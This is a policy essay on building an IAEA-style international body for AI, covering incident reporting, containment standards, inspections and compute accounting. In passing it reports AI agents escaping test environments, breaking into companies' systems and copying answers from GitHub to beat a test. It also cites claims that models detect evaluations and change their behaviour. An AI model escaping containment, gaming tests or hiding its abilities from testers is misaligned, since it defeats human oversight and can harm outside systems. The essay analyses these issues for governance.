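Secrecy is the most manageable problem. Companies want to protect their methods, and a detailed account of an attack could help the next attacker, but a useful report can leave out the technique. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's task and tools, the boundary it crossed, how people detected and stopped it, the effect on outsiders, and the conditions under which testing resumed. Regulators could receive a confidential technical version while the public gets a summary. The IRS has worked similarly for decades. A harder problem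 is that a report may reveal how capable a country's best unreleased model is, and governments that see AI as a strategic race will hesitate to share that with rivals. National confidentiality rules would also need to change, as California's list of permitted recipients shows.

Liability gives company lawyers a reason to advise against reporting. Companies in the United States currently seem to face little legal risk for the hacking itself, because the main federal computer crime law requires proof of intent and, as Fischer and Presta note, there is no clear culprit when an AI system acts by itself. But prosecutors and regulators in several places are now investigating, and a candid report could become evidence. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, recommended legal protection for participating companies and suggested that they might pay a deposit on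 joining, refunded gradually if they reported in good faith.

American aviation offers a precedent for limited protection. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI version could protect reports of near misses while leaving victims free to sue over actual harm. Immunity for breaches like the Australian one would be a mistake, since the company would then have little reason to prevent them.

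Military systems will mostly stay outside international incident reporting. Article 3 of the nuclear convention similarly makes notification voluntary for accidents beyond its main list, which in practice means those with nuclear weapons. The EU AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Excluding military systems leaves a bigger gap in AI than in nuclear power, because armed forces can use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, and a fault found in a classified programme may exist in the civilian product too. Governments are more likely to share news of such faults through a direct line, such as the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, than through an agency with many members.

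Critics worry most about under-reporting, and they have good evidence. Four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, but the Mitiga executive in TechRadar puts the true number at over 80. His figure calls for some caution because it is his own tally and he sells security services, but outsiders have repeatedly found cases before companies announced them. At the August hearing in California, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

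Nuclear reporting has the same weakness, even with a treaty. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium-106, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but no state ever admitted to a release. The stations detected the ruthenium without a state reporting it, whereas an AI agent that logs in with a valid password may leave no trace that a victim would recognise. For AI, the equivalent of those stations would be reliable labels on agents and logs that the agents cannot alter.

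These obstacles make a reporting system incomplete but still useful. Even partial reports would have warned other laboratories in the spring of 2026 about failures that several of them later had. A voluntary exchange is feasible now, but a binding reporting duty between states would take longer because it needs domestic laws that most countries lack.

The United States matters most here because American companies are behind nearly all the known cases. For now, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October document only invites developers to share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, on top of any reports that existing cybersecurity law requires. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that the Congress elected in November might have enough votes to pass mandatory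 reporting over a presidential veto, though he calls this less clear than the support for export controls. Until such a law passes, an international exchange would rely mostly on what American companies choose to disclose and what they file in Brussels.

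## Common standards

An incident report is most useful to other developers when someone turns its lesson into a practice they can follow. In nuclear power, many such lessons end up in the IAEA's safety standards. According to the IAEA, there were about 130 of these standards in 2018, covering subjects from running a reactor to transporting radioactive material.

The IAEA's safety standards have three levels. The top level is a single document of ten general principles. The second is the Safety Requirements, which use the word "shall", and the third is the Safety Guides, which use "should". *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page by the British nuclear regulator ONR, explains that the guides recommend ways to meet the requirements, and that an equivalent alternative is also acceptable.

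### How the IAEA writes a standard

The agency's procedure has 14 steps, which the IAEA (2020) describes in a manual for its drafters. They amount to this:

1. IAEA staff write an outline that explains why the standard is needed. Committees of national experts review it, and so does the Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior officials from national regulators.
2. Staff and invited experts write a draft, which the committees review.
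3. The draft goes to all member states, which usually have about four months to comment.
4. Staff revise the text, and the committees and the commission review it again.
5. The Director General approves a guide. Principles and requirements need the approval of the Board of Governors.

The IAEA's five safety standards committees cover nuclear installations, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies (IAEA, 2024). Reviewers propose new wording line by line and give a reason for each change. Staff then accept, modify or reject each proposal and must explain any modification or rejection, as a 2024 IAEA *Form for Comments* for a guide on leadership and safety culture shows.

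Some of these arguments look petty but affect what people are expected to do under the standard. In comments on the same guide published by the IAEA (2025), a reviewer thought one table belonged in an annex because it only gave examples or background. Under the agency's drafting rules, an annex is limited to such material, while an appendix counts as part of the standard. The reviewer attached a version rewritten as "should" statements in case the agency wanted an appendix.

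The safety culture guide had its first committee review in May 2024 and its second in May 2025, so the middle of the process alone took a year. An AI agency that followed every step would risk publishing rules for models that developers had already retired. The IAEA's *Long term plan for the safety standards* defends the procedure because it produces an international consensus, but suggests using less formal publications for emerging technologies. An AI agency could likewise issue quick technical notes on how to build a secure test environment, and save the full procedure for rules that should last, such as requiring someone other than the builder to test the environment.

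### When a standard binds

An IAEA standard, even one that says "shall", does not by itself bind a state, except in the agency's own operations and the projects it helps. It becomes law when a national regulator puts it into a regulation or a plant's licence. Other organisations can also make it binding. For example, the IAEA's rules on transporting radioactive material are the basis for the dangerous-goods codes for ships and aircraft, which most states must apply under maritime and aviation treaties.

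States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect two years later. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a law on nuclear safety and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. It must also make sure that its plants have safety assessments and emergency plans. Every three years the parties submit national reports and question one another about them at a meeting in Vienna. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025), the convention had 96 parties by the end of 2024. They include the United States, Russia and China.

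The convention left the IAEA's standards non-binding. Its preamble commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards, and the convention has no penalties. Under its strictest provision, Article 6, a country should plan to shut down a plant that it cannot bring up to an adequate level of safety. But the country itself judges whether a plant is safe enough or can be made so, and it may consider its energy needs when it sets the shutdown date.

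After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and that improvements to existing plants pursue the same objective. Several nuclear states, including the United States and Russia, opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has a similar objective but is not binding. The European Union had already put a comparable objective into its own law in 2014. The parties had all accepted a duty to regulate, assess and report, but some would not accept a binding duty to achieve a particular result, and AI standards face much the same division.

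### Process standards and outcome standards

A process standard specifies what a developer must do, such as assess risks before a training run or keep certain records. An outcome standard specifies a result the developer must achieve or a level it must not exceed. The most important outcome standards for AI would set a maximum tolerable capability or risk.

| Subject | Process standard | Outcome standard |
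|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a set list of risks before training and again before release, and record the method | Keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe below a stated figure |
| Containment | Test the barriers before each series of runs, and log all traffic | Build no model that can escape from a standard test environment |
| Security of model weights | Limit who can copy the weights, and have outsiders try to steal them | Keep no model above a stated capability, because no security would be enough |
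| Test reporting | Report the tools, time and number of attempts that the model had | Release no model that scores above a stated limit |

A company could follow every process standard in the table and still train the most capable model in the world. This makes agreement much easier for a government that doesn't trust its rivals, because it can accept these standards without giving up any lead. The outcome standards would all stop some models at some point. A limit above what any developer can reach has no effect yet, but a lower one acts as a frontier control because it restricts the leading developer first.

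A limit on risk seems to be a partial exception, since a developer could meet it by improving safeguards without changing the model's abilities. That may often work for dangers such as help with making biological weapons. But if no known safeguard brings the risk below the limit, the developer can comply only by not building or releasing the model. A government that agrees to a maximum risk can't know in advance whether safeguards will be enough.

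Process standards also burden developers. Strong security for model weights, for example, costs money and slows researchers down, so a company that adopts it may fall behind one that doesn't. One added clause can also turn a process standard into a limit. A requirement to assess risk before training leaves the decision with the developer, but it becomes a licensing requirement if training cannot begin until the agency accepts the assessment.

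Nuclear safety has outcome standards that nearly everyone accepts. The IAEA's requirements limit a radiation worker's dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and the public's dose from planned activities to 1 millisievert a year. These limits work partly because instruments can measure radiation and decades of medical evidence link dose to cancer risk. They also do not restrict the size or number of reactors, so no state has to give up an advantage to meet them.

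AI has no standard unit comparable to the millisievert for radiation dose. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by scientists from 11 countries, including the United States and China, calls for precise, repeatable ways to measure AI systems. It also calls for better ways to assess dangerous capabilities, the tendency to use them, and the risk of losing control. Researchers can't yet convert the number of test problems a model solves into a probability of harm that people in different countries would accept as valid.

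Completing a task in a test proves that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. A limit on capability would therefore be easier to enforce against a developer that tests thoroughly than against one that tests carelessly. A standard for reporting tests would help, because other laboratories could repeat the tests under the same conditions. It would also have to come before any credible outcome standard.

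### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter proposing an international body to set containment standards and record failures. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Reuters, in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, counted around 400 signatories from 34 countries. The number rose to 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

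The letter, prompted by the summer's breaches, is about cyber-capable models, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who signed it, told BetaKit that the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The letter reflects both groups, calling for more research on alignment, so that models behave more predictably, and for stronger barriers around them. It also criticises the companies, calling the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as Lowyat.NET reported in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

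dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reproduces the three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems". They should be cautious and "initially default to air gapping", which means isolating the models from outside networks.
- An international body should standardise the best methods of alignment and containment that allow a model more outside access than an air gap does. Governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity should be consulted when it is set up. The body should also record and track containment failures.
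- Developers must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to the body, which would eventually make them public, so that others can learn from them and hold the companies to account.

According to the letter, a model with internet access can do more useful work, but nobody can predict its behaviour well. InfoCom reports that the signatories want the model's permissions weighed against that uncertainty, including the possibility that it has goals its developers did not intend.

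The proposed body would write standards and keep a register. Several news reports called it a regulator, but the three recommendations do not mention inspectors, fines or authority to stop a model. Reuters also reported a call for "independent oversight", without saying who would carry it out. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, another signatory, said that countries could share incident reports without adopting a single system of regulation, according to Arab48. Among the proposals described so far, this proposal is the closest to a limited agency, though it includes only two of the four functions.

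The letter's "must" is weak because an open letter cannot oblige anyone to report, and the recommendations do not specify a law that would. The letter also does not specify how long "initially" should last, though the wording suggests that air gaps are a stopgap until the body agrees on something better. But the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* estimates that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will probably take years, while AI capabilities are improving much faster. If governments made air gaps compulsory until the standard was ready, the body writing it would in effect decide when cyber-capable models could go online, which would come close to a frontier control.

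Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to humanity's existence. He disagrees with many signatories about the long-term danger, but hardly at all about what went wrong in the test environments. Containment standards are meant to address engineering failures, so he could support one without changing his mind about existential risk.

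Government objections may matter more. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hold back innovation, according to *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, an AFP report published by NDTV. Both positions are compatible with a voluntary standard, but they make the EU and the US less likely to put much effort into a new organisation to write one.

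### Who could write the standards

Existing organisations could do at least part of the work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, each have one vote. The committee has the broadest membership of any candidate for this work. Under world trade rules, governments are also expected to base technical regulations for products on international standards where suitable ones exist.

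The weakness of ISO and IEC is the content of their standards. Their main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI risks but leaves it to choose most of the controls. Anthropic was certified under the standard in January 2025, and its models still broke into three companies' systems during tests in 2026. A management standard can require a company to have a containment policy, but someone who has recently tested frontier agents has to specify what a good policy contains.

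The AI security institutes have that experience. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network in November 2024 and have since tested the same models together to compare their methods. But the network has no procedure for adopting standards, and China was not among its founders. The institutes also depend on access to models, which governments can take away. CNA reports that until 11 October 2026 the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AISI early access for safety testing.

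The EU code of practice goes further than either, because the AI Office can enforce the law behind it. Independent experts led the drafting and finished in July 2025, after less than a year, which is fast by the IAEA's standards. The code addresses outcomes by requiring every signatory to define the levels of risk it considers acceptable, explain them, and not proceed if a model exceeds them. Letting each company set its own limits made agreement possible, but it also lets a company choose limits it expects never to reach. The code has no legal force outside Europe, and Meta declined to sign it.

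In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American body funded by the industry. According to the Chinese news site ScienceNet, frontier companies would at first voluntarily submit their models for review in the 30 days before release, but approval would later become compulsory. The plan would give reviewers the access to the newest models that ISO and IEC lack, but the body would be judging the companies that fund it. Once approval became compulsory, it would also be licensing models, not just writing standards.

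American nuclear power suggests that an industry-funded standards body can work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which writes performance objectives and evaluates its members' plants. But a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses the plants and can shut them down. Without a regulator behind it, an industry body would find it harder to refuse a large member. Foreign governments would also probably not treat an American industry body's rules as neutral.

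The most practical arrangement would divide the work. The institutes could draft technical rules for containment and test reporting, since they run such tests themselves. ISO and IEC could turn the more stable rules into international standards with Chinese participation, and the EU could refer to them in future versions of its code. A limited agency would then mainly keep the versions consistent and revise them when incident reports showed a gap. This might not need many staff, but someone would have to do it, because none of the four bodies has the task now.

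### A containment rule, word by word

Containment is a good test of whether a standard can be precise. A first version, written in the IAEA's style, might read:

> A developer shall test a cyber-capable model only in an environment that cannot send data to any system outside the developer's control. Before each series of tests, a person who did not build the environment shall try to send data out of it and record the result. The developer shall keep the network logs for one year where the model cannot alter them.

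An inspector could check most of this by reading the record, repeating the attempt and looking at the logs. The rule would also have prevented some real failures. InfoCom reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into the three companies because a testing partner's environment was online by mistake. One attempt to send data out would have exposed that error.

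An attempt to breach the barrier would be a less reliable check for a model that looks for weaknesses in it. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. A person who checks the barrier for an afternoon may miss a route that such a model would find. The rule could require a more thorough attack, perhaps with the help of another model, but the parties would have to agree on how thorough it must be.

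"Cannot send data" is also ambiguous, so two companies could adopt the same wording and have very different levels of protection. dpa-AFX defines an air gap as physical or logical isolation, while AFP describes it as physically cutting a model off from the internet. Logical isolation relies on software and settings, so it is cheaper and works in an ordinary data centre, but a wrong setting can defeat it. Physical isolation is safer, but a frontier model runs on many connected chips, so a developer might have to set aside a whole cluster for tests.

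The rule should also name one organisation as responsible for each test, whoever owns the computers. Anthropic's partner ran the environment that was online by mistake, so Anthropic could argue that a system run by a contractor was within its control or outside it, whichever suited it.

Harmless contact with the internet will also cause arguments. Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment and copied answers from the public site GitHub. No system was damaged, and a developer might ask for an exception that lets models read public pages. But a model can send data out by hiding it in the address of a page it requests, so the exception would weaken the rule considerably. Some tests need even more access. The rule would have forbidden AISI's July tests, which allowed open internet access. An exemption for government testers would be reasonable,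 but companies would soon ask for one as well.

The hardest term to define is "cyber-capable". A standard could set a capability threshold, such as a score on ExploitGym, above which developers must contain the model. This would not limit what anyone may build, but developers could dispute the score, because it depends on the tools and time the model gets and on whether its safeguards are switched on. They would also have to test the model before knowing whether it needed containment, and an uncontained test could itself cause the accident that containment is meant to prevent. It would be safer to treat every new frontier model as cyber-capable until tests in a contained environment show that it is not.

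## Inspections: invited reviews and compulsory checks

Someone has to check whether developers follow a containment rule. An international agency could do this by copying either the IAEA's invited peer reviews or its compulsory safeguards checks. People call both inspections, though the IAEA describes its reviews of power plants as "neither a regulatory inspection nor audit against national codes and standards".

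### An invited review of a power plant

The IAEA set up its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme in 1982, in response to the Three Mile Island accident. The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. By October 2021, according to the IAEA (2021), teams had carried out 211 missions at 118 plants in 37 countries.

A country starts the process by asking for a mission. The IAEA appoints a team leader from its own staff. Between 12 and 18 months before the visit, the leader meets the plant's managers to agree on what the team will review. The plant assesses itself against the IAEA's standards and prepares a package of documents. The leader recruits up to 16 experts, each with at least ten years in the nuclear field and five as a supervisor. None may come from the host country.

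At the plant, the experts read procedures, interview staff and watch people work. Each afternoon they write up their notes and compare their concerns. They have to tie every recommendation to a requirement in an IAEA safety standard, which makes it harder for a reviewer to insist on the way things are done at home. On the last day they present their findings to the plant.

The plant and the national regulator can comment on the report before the team leader finishes it. The IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* explains that only the agency, the plant's operator and the regulator receive the report at first. This restriction ends after 90 days unless the host country asks to keep it. About 18 months after the mission, three to five team members return and judge whether each issue has been resolved or has seen satisfactory or insufficient progress.

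Nobody can make a plant act on a review team's advice, but most plants do. In 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018, the IAEA found that plants had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95 per cent of the issues. This figure somewhat overstates compliance, because it counts unfinished work and covers only plants that had asked for a review and accepted a second visit.

The IRRS, the IAEA's review of national regulators, works in much the same way. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) says that a team visited Japan from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and that the IAEA sent its report on 6 May. China has also asked for a mission, and NEI Magazine lists American and Russian experts among the 24 people who spent 12 days there. So rival powers do let each other's experts look at their regulators when the subject is safety and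 the host has invited them.

An AI equivalent of OSART might review the environment in which a developer tests cyber-capable models. Experts from other countries' AI security institutes could read the logs, interview the engineers and try to send data out of the environment. Preparation would have to be finished within weeks, because a developer may rebuild its test environment several times in 18 months. The review would also have to cover security, which OSART teams do not, because containment is largely a security matter.

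Finding reviewers would probably be the hardest part. An engineer from one nuclear plant can review another plant without learning much that is commercially valuable. But most people who know how to contain a frontier model work for a competitor of the company under review, or for a government that wants to know what the model can do.

### From a declaration to a special inspection

Safeguards start with paperwork. In a country that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons, the process runs roughly as follows:

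1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility.
2. Inspectors visit each facility to check that it matches the design.
3. They install cameras, and put seals on containers and equipment that will show whether anyone has opened them.
4. On routine visits they examine the accounts, count and measure the material, and take samples for a laboratory.
5. Analysts compare the results with the state's reports, satellite images and public sources.
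6. If something does not fit, the agency asks the state to explain.

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the frequency of routine inspections depends on the type of facility, the amount of material and how quickly it passes through. Because these visits do not depend on suspicion, inspectors can make them without accusing anyone, which is useful diplomatically.

The IAEA's inspections are a large operation. In 2023 the agency carried out 3,136 verifications at nuclear sites and spent 14,302 days in the field. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 3,000 verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals for 2025.

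The cameras and seals save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. If a seal is intact, they can assume that the material behind it is still there. A gap in this record is hard to repair. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the nuclear material at the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025, which its inspectors still could not enter. It will have to reconstruct what happened to the material during the gap.

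When the agency finds an inconsistency, it first asks for more information. It can also repeat its measurements, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that this sometimes requires shutting down a process line while people recount the stock. Beyond that, it can request a special inspection, with access to places inspectors would not normally enter.

Special inspections are very rare. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT. Inspectors never saw what was in the two sites, but other governments learned a good deal from the refusal.

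For a long time, safeguards focused on what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a site where they had regularly checked declared material. In response, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state can accept it on top of its safeguards agreement, and must then declare more of its nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors. Inspectors can enter these places within 24 hours, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and did so 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. By 2023, 142 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force.

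Iraq's declaration was accurate about the material it listed but left out the secret programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows this distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. An AI inspector could check that a list of data centres was correct by visiting the ones on it, but checking that it was complete would require searching for others.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

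At each facility, inspectors check a simple sum:

**opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for**

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 600 kg of plutonium, receives 1,400 kg, ships 1,350 kg and measures 648 kg at the end. It should have 650 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for.

The difference is almost never zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore ask whether it is bigger than such errors can explain. They also compare it with 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly the amount of plutonium a state would need for a first bomb.

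At very large plants this method is not precise enough by itself. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the error is 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the amount that matters. The agency makes up for this with cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

The calculation works because stealing plutonium reduces the amount left in the plant, which leaves a gap in the accounts, and because the amount needed for a bomb changes little from year to year.

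### What an AI inspector could count

The nearest thing to a measurable quantity in AI is training compute, which depends on four numbers:

**training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time**

The second number is the maximum speed of one chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

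At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second together perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations per second. They would need 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in several sets of rules.

An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed. Electricity meters and logs give a fair idea of how long they ran. Utilisation is harder to establish, because it mostly comes from the developer's own records. But the inspector can set an upper limit without it. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, the same chips would need 116 days. If the developer installed them three months ago, nobody has trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations on those chips alone, whatever the records say. (The parties would have to agree on what counts as an operation, since many chips run faster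 when they do less precise arithmetic.)

Inspectors could also compare the chip-hours available with those the operator can account for. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can attribute 6.9 million of them to declared training, customers' queries, repairs and idle time, 300,000 are missing. At 40 per cent utilisation, those would be enough for about 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The operator would have to hide that many chip-hours every month for 19 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

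The weak point of this balance is that it relies on the operator to label each hour of chip use. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so a dishonest operator could report training as customer use. To catch this, one proposal Belfield describes has an auditor send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

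Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors could check random racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Keeping inspectors away from the models matters politically as well as commercially. He points out that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. It also describes a four-level scale of AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. The highest level, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

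The workload seems manageable if inspectors concentrate on a few sites. In 2023 the IAEA averaged about four and a half days in the field per verification. At that rate, monthly visits to the ten largest data centres would take around 550 days a year, less than 4 per cent of the IAEA's 2023 total. AI inspections might well take longer, since there is no established procedure for them. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research now could reduce the cost of checks and the security worries about them. He is less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, which he thinks face severe political obstacles.

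### What compute accounting misses

A complete account of every chip-hour would still leave several ways to obtain a dangerous model.

The most obvious way to obtain a model without training one is to copy it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a hand-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

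Developers can also spread training over several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could complete the run described above in the same 289 days if the connections between them were good enough. No single site would look as if it were training a frontier model. An inspector would have to add up the totals from all the sites, which might be in several countries.

Fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run, can give a model new skills or stop it refusing dangerous requests, often with very little compute. The 10,000 chips in the example could perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold, in about seven hours, and an inspector who had checked the original run would have no reason to notice.

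Better algorithms also make the threshold less effective, but more slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, after three years a developer needs only an eighth as much. A run that took 289 days would then take 36 and fall far below the threshold. Belfield says governments intend the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. That keeps the burden on industry low, but a government worried about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

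*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that ideal coordination might be based on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It relies on compute thresholds instead because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that approach.

### Do inspectors need to measure ability?

Belfield answers the usual objection that software is intangible by pointing to the physical chips and power stations behind it. This does not fully answer a version of the objection in Rost (2026), *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost argues that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but that there is no equivalent measurement of what an AI system can do. A model may also hide its abilities from a less capable tester, a problem that inspectors do not face when counting centrifuges.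 Rost reports that frontier models can recognise a test with up to 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their behaviour.

He is right that no test can certify a model as harmless, but nuclear inspectors don't measure ability either. Japan could probably build a bomb fairly quickly, yet the IAEA doesn't try to assess how good Japan's physicists are. It tracks a material that every bomb needs. Belfield's scheme treats compute in the same way, and the disagreement is about whether compute is as indispensable as that material. It probably is for training the largest models, at least for now, but not for copying or modifying an existing model.

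Rost's objection does not apply to much of what a limited agency would inspect. An inspector can check a test environment's connections and logs without knowing how clever the model is. The objection applies only when the inspector has to judge whether a barrier would hold against a model that is better than any human at finding weaknesses.

### Which IAEA tools could transfer

The most detailed comparison is Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), a paper for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). She examines whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in safeguards could have an AI version. She takes no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI. She discusses three tools at length, rating one highly feasible, one moderately feasible and one hardly feasible at present.

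The highly feasible option is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, government documents, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and software tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. An AI version could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec points out that independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company.

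She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and some report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add incident reports, the results of attempts to make the model misbehave, and news of outside audits. But a company can stop reporting voluntarily whenever it likes.

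She gives her low rating to hardware inventories, the AI version of the list of nuclear material that a facility must submit. A company would confidentially report all the chips, processors, memory, network equipment and cooling systems at a data centre. She thinks this needs a central body with the power to demand the list, and no such body exists.

These ratings measure how easily someone could start using each tool, and ranking the tools by how much they could prove would almost reverse the order. A public database can show that a company has announced a data centre, but only a verified inventory can show how many chips are inside. Krawec may also be too pessimistic about inventories. Belfield calculates that a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. His 2024 list would need some additions, but the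 United States could require most of those reports under its own law.

Krawec's most useful lesson is that the IAEA looks for contradictions between a state's reports, its inspectors' findings and information from other sources. If a company declares 10,000 chips but its supplier recorded 15,000, an inspector knows to ask about the other 5,000. The AI database would be worth building just to find such discrepancies.

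### Certifying countries instead of companies

The IAEA inspects individual facilities, whereas the 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions. According to Belfield, the models for this are the aviation body ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering.

ICAO, for instance, audits countries rather than airlines. It checks whether a country has proper aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and aircraft. Other countries can then decide whether to let that country's airlines land. Trager and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, in which countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from places without a certificate.

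The arrangement reveals fewer secrets because no foreigner has to enter a data centre or see a model, and a small staff could run it. In the nuclear case, an IRRS mission already does most of what the arrangement would require, but it doesn't give a pass or fail.

But an agency can only certify national regulators where they exist. The EU has its AI Office, but the United States, where most of the leading companies are, has no federal regulator with a general power to inspect frontier developers. California's reporting law would hardly be enough for an agency to certify the country. A national regulator may also be lenient with a company that its government regards as a strategic asset. This is less of a problem in aviation, because the people killed when supervision is lax tend to be the country's own passengers.

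Belfield treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and a mixture would be sensible. The agency could review a country's system of supervision, then visit a few randomly chosen facilities to see whether the system works in practice. The country would have to agree to the visits but not have to open every data centre.

### The access that AI testers have now

Britain's AISI is the nearest thing to a foreign inspector of American AI models, and it works only with companies' consent. Rost notes that it has no basis in legislation and cannot compel a company to hand over a model, change it or delay its release. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also tests under voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The outside audits in September's White House Accord would also be voluntary.

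This access is fragile. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but on 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received early access.

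Three more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies did not reply when ITPro asked them to confirm this.

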